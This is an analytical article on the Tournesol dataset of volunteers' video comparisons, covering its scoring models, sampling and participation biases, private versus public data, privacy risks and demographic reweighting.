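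In 1,000 runs on 20 simulated items, the channel model needed far fewer comparisons than the standard model to reach the same accuracy. But the simulated true scores included channel effects, so the test doesn't measure how well a channel predicts a real contributor's opinion of its videos. The public dataset could help measure this.

The same problem affects language models. Fageot and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training a model to prefer one answer over another made it less likely to produce the preferred answer. According to their summary, *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot, Hoang and others, 2025) proved a weak guarantee for nonlinear models, called local pairwise monotonicity, and suggested that stronger guarantees are unlikely to hold.

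### Ratings as well as comparisons

Tournesol initially chose comparisons over star ratings, a choice Fageot and colleagues reconsidered in their 2026 paper. Their model, SCoRa, treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality. It estimates that item's score along with the others, so it can combine ratings and comparisons in one calculation.

In the first experiments, ratings and comparisons took equal effort, and mixing them brought no benefit. Ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even split all approached the true scores as the amount of data grew, and comparisons alone did slightly better.

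Fageot and colleagues then changed the conditions to resemble a recommender system. Errors on the best items counted far more than errors on the rest, and a few items had much higher scores than the others. A comparison took three or eight times as much effort as a rating. The simulated person rated items first, and the model used those ratings to choose promising items for comparison. Under these conditions, combining ratings and comparisons worked best. In the most striking case, the weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 with either method alone to over 0.9 with both. The proportions hardly mattered as long as each method got at least 10% of the effort.

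Part of this gain could have come from concentrating comparisons on the best items, which the comparisons-only condition did not do. Fageot and colleagues checked this by using comparisons in the first round too, but starting with ratings still gave the best result.

The jump from 0.6 to 0.9 is not a forecast for Tournesol, because it required a budget of 100,000 units of effort for 100 items. Split evenly, that budget would cover 50,000 ratings and 6,250 comparisons, so the same person would rate each item 500 times. Fageot and colleagues call it unrealistic to collect several independent ratings of one item from one user. The gains were also smaller with smaller budgets.

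Tournesol's data influenced one assumption in the design, that a few items far outscore the rest. Fageot and colleagues justify this assumption by citing the platform's second paper, which observed large differences among top videos. Some of those differences may come from the scoring method, since answers at either end of the slider produce disproportionately large scores.

Tournesol's comparison records contain no direct ratings, so researchers can't test SCoRa's main result on them alone. In 2024 Hoang and colleagues listed direct ratings and the learning of volitions among possible additions to Solidago. For volitions, they cited *Volition Learning* (2023) by Mohamed Lechiakh and Alexandre Maurer. Maurer had also co-written Tournesol's founding paper.

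## Whose judgments does the dataset represent, and what is missing from it?

The dataset represents the judgments of volunteers who care enough about YouTube's recommendations to compare videos for free. They aren't a random sample of a wider population, so their average opinion isn't an estimate of what the public thinks. In 2021, soon after the platform opened, Hoang and colleagues predicted "huge participation imbalances", with young, male, technology-minded people overrepresented. They expected Tournesol to resemble other online projects in this respect, such as the Moral Machine, which asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should save in a crash.

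The statistics in the 2021 paper describe how much the top contributors supplied and how two of them used the slider. They don't test the prediction, because they aren't broken down by age, sex, country, language or politics. Tournesol asked contributors for demographic details partly to measure this kind of bias, but people could decline to answer or answer privately.

Hoang's YouTube channel offers some indirect evidence about who contributes. It is in French, according to Waag's *Science4All* page, and the French association Lecture Jeunesse describes the audience of French science YouTubers as mostly male and their videos as appealing mainly to people aged 25 to 34. If Hoang recruited many contributors through his channel, Tournesol probably inherited some of that profile. Fewer than one in twenty of the channel's 220,000 subscribers would have had to join to account for all 10,000 active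 users in 2024. A dominant French-speaking core is therefore plausible, but this doesn't show that there is one. VentureBeat reported that Tournesol made recommendations in English, French and German. A researcher could settle part of the question by looking up the language of each video in the public dataset and counting the comparisons that involve each language.

An unbalanced sample matters most when the groups in it judge differently, and whether they do depends on the subject. *Deep Learning the City* (2016) describes Place Pulse 2.0, a dataset of volunteers' comparisons of street photographs, and cites earlier work in which age, gender and location did not drive people's preferences. VentureBeat, by contrast, cites a popular set of film ratings that contained more ratings from men, which could lead an algorithm to give women less relevant suggestions. Judgments about which videos deserve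 a wide audience seem closer to the film ratings, especially when the videos are political.

### A few people supply most of the comparisons

In May 2021, when Tournesol was very new, a few contributors supplied most of its ratings. Its comparisons may have become less concentrated since, because a few enthusiasts can easily dominate a new platform. Participation in Place Pulse was also uneven, but less so. Its 81,630 volunteers made about 1.17 million comparisons. Only 30 of them made more than 1,000 each, and the most active made 7,168, so those 30 supplied at most about 18% of the total.

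Tournesol limits how far one person can move a video's global score. But the limit applies to each video separately, so someone who compares 2,000 videos can influence 2,000 scores. On many of those videos she will be one of very few voters, and she also helps decide which videos have scores.

The limit is weaker when the software puts different people's scores on a common scale. In the second paper, Hoang and colleagues chose accuracy over security for the active contributors who set that scale, because there were few of them and scaling did not seem "too critical". They were more careful with the measure of spread, where they weighted each score in inverse proportion to the number of videos its contributor had compared, so that the most active people would not dominate it.

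None of this protects someone who trains a model directly on the comparisons. Suppose ten contributors have made 2,000 comparisons each and another 990 have made five each. The ten are 1% of the contributors but supply 80% of the data, so a model that treats all comparisons equally will mostly reflect their tastes. Testing the model on a random sample of comparisons won't reveal the problem, because the same ten people will supply most of the sample. It would be better to leave some contributors out of the training data, test the model on their comparisons, and average the results by person.

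### Mostly good videos, with few links between some of them

Contributors mostly compare videos they already think well of, so Tournesol shifts its scale to put about 15% of rated videos below zero. The shift makes zero a more sensible default for videos that nobody has compared, but it adds no information about bad ones. The founders wanted the dataset to record what algorithms should stop recommending as well as what they should recommend, but contributors' choices leave little evidence about what to stop recommending. A model trained on these comparisons might rank two good lectures sensibly but fail to recognise a scam, because the dataset contains so few.

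The same selection is an advantage for ranking the best videos. Fageot and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that it may take no effort to see that a climate-denial video is harmful and a climate expert's talk is reliable. Choosing which of two good explainers deserves more recommendations is harder and gives an algorithm more information. Tournesol's contributors have probably made many of these harder comparisons.

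Many videos are also linked to the rest by only a few comparisons. The model computes each person's individual scores from that person's comparisons alone, and these can fall into separate groups even when the network of everyone's comparisons looks well connected. Within each group, that person's raw scores add up to zero.

Suppose a contributor prefers one physics lecture to another and one miracle-cure video to another, both with a strength of 5 on the slider, but never compares a lecture with a miracle-cure video. The better lecture and the less bad miracle-cure video both get a raw score of +0.86. Rescaling her scores can't separate them, because it changes both in the same way. Only other contributors' opinions can correct the global scores.

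The founders hoped to help by suggesting which videos to compare. The most useful comparisons often involve videos with few ratings or connect distant parts of the network, but it is easiest for contributors to compare videos they have just watched, which may already have many links. A good suggestion has to balance usefulness and ease, which the founders listed as an open research problem.

The 2025 model from Fageot and colleagues could also fill some gaps. Besides grouping videos by channel, it can include a network of known similarities, which moves the scores of related videos closer together. This would improve estimates for rarely compared videos if the similarities predict people's opinions well. But the estimates would rest partly on an assumption about the videos, so researchers should keep them separate from scores based on direct comparisons.

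### The same answer can mean different things

In 2021 the founders attributed the differences between "aidjango", who used the slider cautiously, and "le_science4all", who used it more boldly, to rating style rather than real disagreement. That may be too strong, since similar videos don't guarantee similar opinions, but because rating styles can differ, researchers shouldn't assume that a 9 from one person reflects a stronger conviction than a 4 from another.

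Tournesol corrects part of this by stretching or shrinking each person's scores to fit a common scale. This works only if the person and a contributor who helped set the scale have both given clearly different scores to the same two videos. Someone with 19 comparisons may share no such pair with any of those contributors, in which case the 2023 version of the software left the spread of their scores unchanged. People who have made the fewest comparisons are therefore the least likely to get this correction.

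Stretching also can't correct every difference in how people use the slider. One person may use only the middle and the two ends, while another uses every position. A researcher who works with the raw comparisons can avoid much of the problem by keeping only which video won, but this discards information about the strength of each judgment.

The optional criteria are another source of confusion, because contributors may not have read the definitions. "Resilience to backfiring risks" is hard to understand from its name alone. Someone might judge "diversity and inclusion" by who appears in a video, although the definition also asks whether the video appeals to minority groups. Making these criteria optional should reduce careless answers, but contributors may still interpret them differently.

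In 2021 the founders were studying how contributors think when they compare videos. They took the idea from interviews with people who had helped design an algorithm for distributing food donations and felt that the work had improved their ethical judgment. If comparing videos has a similar effect, a person's earlier and later answers may reflect different standards.

### What private comparisons take away

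Private comparisons can change the scores of public videos. Suppose a contributor publicly rates videos A and B as equal, then privately compares A with C and prefers A as strongly as the scale allows. With the 2024 settings, her raw scores from both comparisons are about +3.0 for A, +2.8 for B and −5.7 for C. From the public comparison alone, A and B both get zero. A researcher who uses only the public dataset would miss her low opinion of C and get the wrong scores for A and B.

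Differences like this affect the global scores. The public and full datasets produce similar graphs, but this is only mildly reassuring, because two sets of scores can have the same overall distribution and still give particular videos very different scores.

The public data on politically risky videos may also be slanted as well as incomplete. For a video attacking a government, the public comparisons may come mainly from the government's supporters and from people safely abroad, while its critics at home answer privately. The website still counts these critics' private answers but gives them half the voting right of public ones, which reduces the influence of the people with the best reasons to hide their answers.

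Researchers could look for the effect by recomputing global scores from the public dataset and comparing them with the published ones. If they matched the software version and settings, large gaps would suggest that private judgments matter for those videos. Someone trying to uncover private opinions could use a similar method. If the contributor's published scores for A and B were about +3 and her only public comparison was a tie, an observer could guess that she had privately compared one of them with something she thought much worse.

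### The privacy cost of public comparisons

A public comparison reveals the contributor's opinion and usually shows that they have watched both videos. A few hundred comparisons under one username could reveal a person's politics, religion or health worries. Many people use the same username on several websites, so a reader may be able to link the comparisons to a real name. If a contributor later regrets making their comparisons public, Tournesol can't recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

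Replacing usernames with random codes would protect contributors only a little, because anyone with an earlier copy of the public dataset could match a contributor's distinctive pattern of comparisons to the original username. Researchers who republish the data could reduce this risk by releasing only totals for each video, but this would remove the information about individual disagreement that makes the dataset unusual.

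In 2021 the founders said that deeper analysis was needed to establish how well their algorithms protected private ratings. They also wanted Tournesol to stop being a single point of failure for private data, perhaps by spreading storage and computation across contributors' devices.

People may also answer differently when their comparisons are public. Someone who knows that colleagues can look up her comparisons might favour a worthy lecture over the comedy she would otherwise recommend.

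### Checks on fake accounts don't make the sample representative

Tournesol's security checks address whether each account belongs to a different real person, but not whether those people are representative. A thousand EPFL students with one account each would pass every test for fake accounts, yet their judgments would be little evidence of what pensioners in Brazil want YouTube to recommend.

The checks can even make the sample less representative. Hoang and colleagues admitted in 2021 that relying on trusted email domains excluded most potential contributors, and in 2023 they called it very exclusive. Tournesol's managers choose the trusted domains by hand, including those of EPFL, the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders. An early forum post, *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, described the project as a database of experts' preferences and encouraged students and researchers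 to sign up with their institutional addresses so that their judgments would count.

Vouching may broaden the group of trusted users only slowly. Every chain of vouches starts with someone who has a trusted email address, and people tend to know others like themselves, so trust will probably spread first to the friends and colleagues of academics.

In 2023, inclusion in the public dataset depended on privacy settings, with no stated requirement that contributors be trusted. The raw comparisons may therefore represent a broader group than the global scores do and include more data from fake accounts. Researchers can reduce this risk by removing untrusted contributors, but the remaining data then represents a narrower group.

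### Would it help to give some groups more weight?

In 2021 the founders suggested giving stronger voting rights to people from underrepresented communities. VentureBeat later reported that the founders were still looking for ways to give these groups as much influence as dominant ones "like white men". The voting rights in the 2023 paper depend on trust and privacy settings, with no adjustment for demographics.

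Survey researchers often use this kind of reweighting. Suppose 900 of 1,000 contributors are men and 100 are women. To give the two groups equal influence, each woman's vote must count nine times as much as each man's. This makes the estimate less precise, because half the total weight then rests on only 100 people. By a standard formula, the estimate is about as precise as one from 360 people with equal weights.

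The drawback is greater for individual videos, which usually have few voters. If nine men and one woman have compared a video, her vote would count as much as all of theirs. That conflicts with Tournesol's aim of limiting any one person's influence, and it would give attackers a reason to lie, since a man who claimed to be a woman would multiply his influence by nine. Vouching doesn't prevent this, because so far people vouch only that someone is a real person with one active account.

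To reweight contributors, Tournesol also needs to know who belongs to which group. If only a third of contributors give their sex, it has to guess the weights of the rest or leave them unadjusted. It could use private answers on its own server, but outside researchers couldn't then reproduce the scores. Publishing the weights would let them do so, but a weight nine times the usual size would reveal the answer the contributor wanted to keep private.

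Weighting the data also requires choosing which population to match. Hoang told VentureBeat that everyone has a stake in what recommender systems distribute, whether or not they use social media, which suggests matching all of humanity. But the founders wanted to give experts more voting rights on technical subjects such as vaccination, especially when judging reliability. These aims can conflict because a representative sample makes sense for deciding what people value, but a video's accuracy doesn't depend on how many people believe it.

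Tournesol plans to show the votes of groups such as journalists and subject experts separately, which would avoid some of these choices. Readers could then see where groups disagree without anyone deciding how much each group should count. This would still require reliable information about who belongs to each group, and publishing a small group's votes could reveal its members' opinions.

Even perfect weighting would be accurate only if the women on Tournesol think like women elsewhere, although they too chose to join a website about recommendation algorithms. Weighting also can't recover opinions that no contributor holds, so Tournesol has to recruit different people to get them. Hoang told VentureBeat that a lack of data was "by far" the platform's main limitation, and that it desperately needed more people to review videos.
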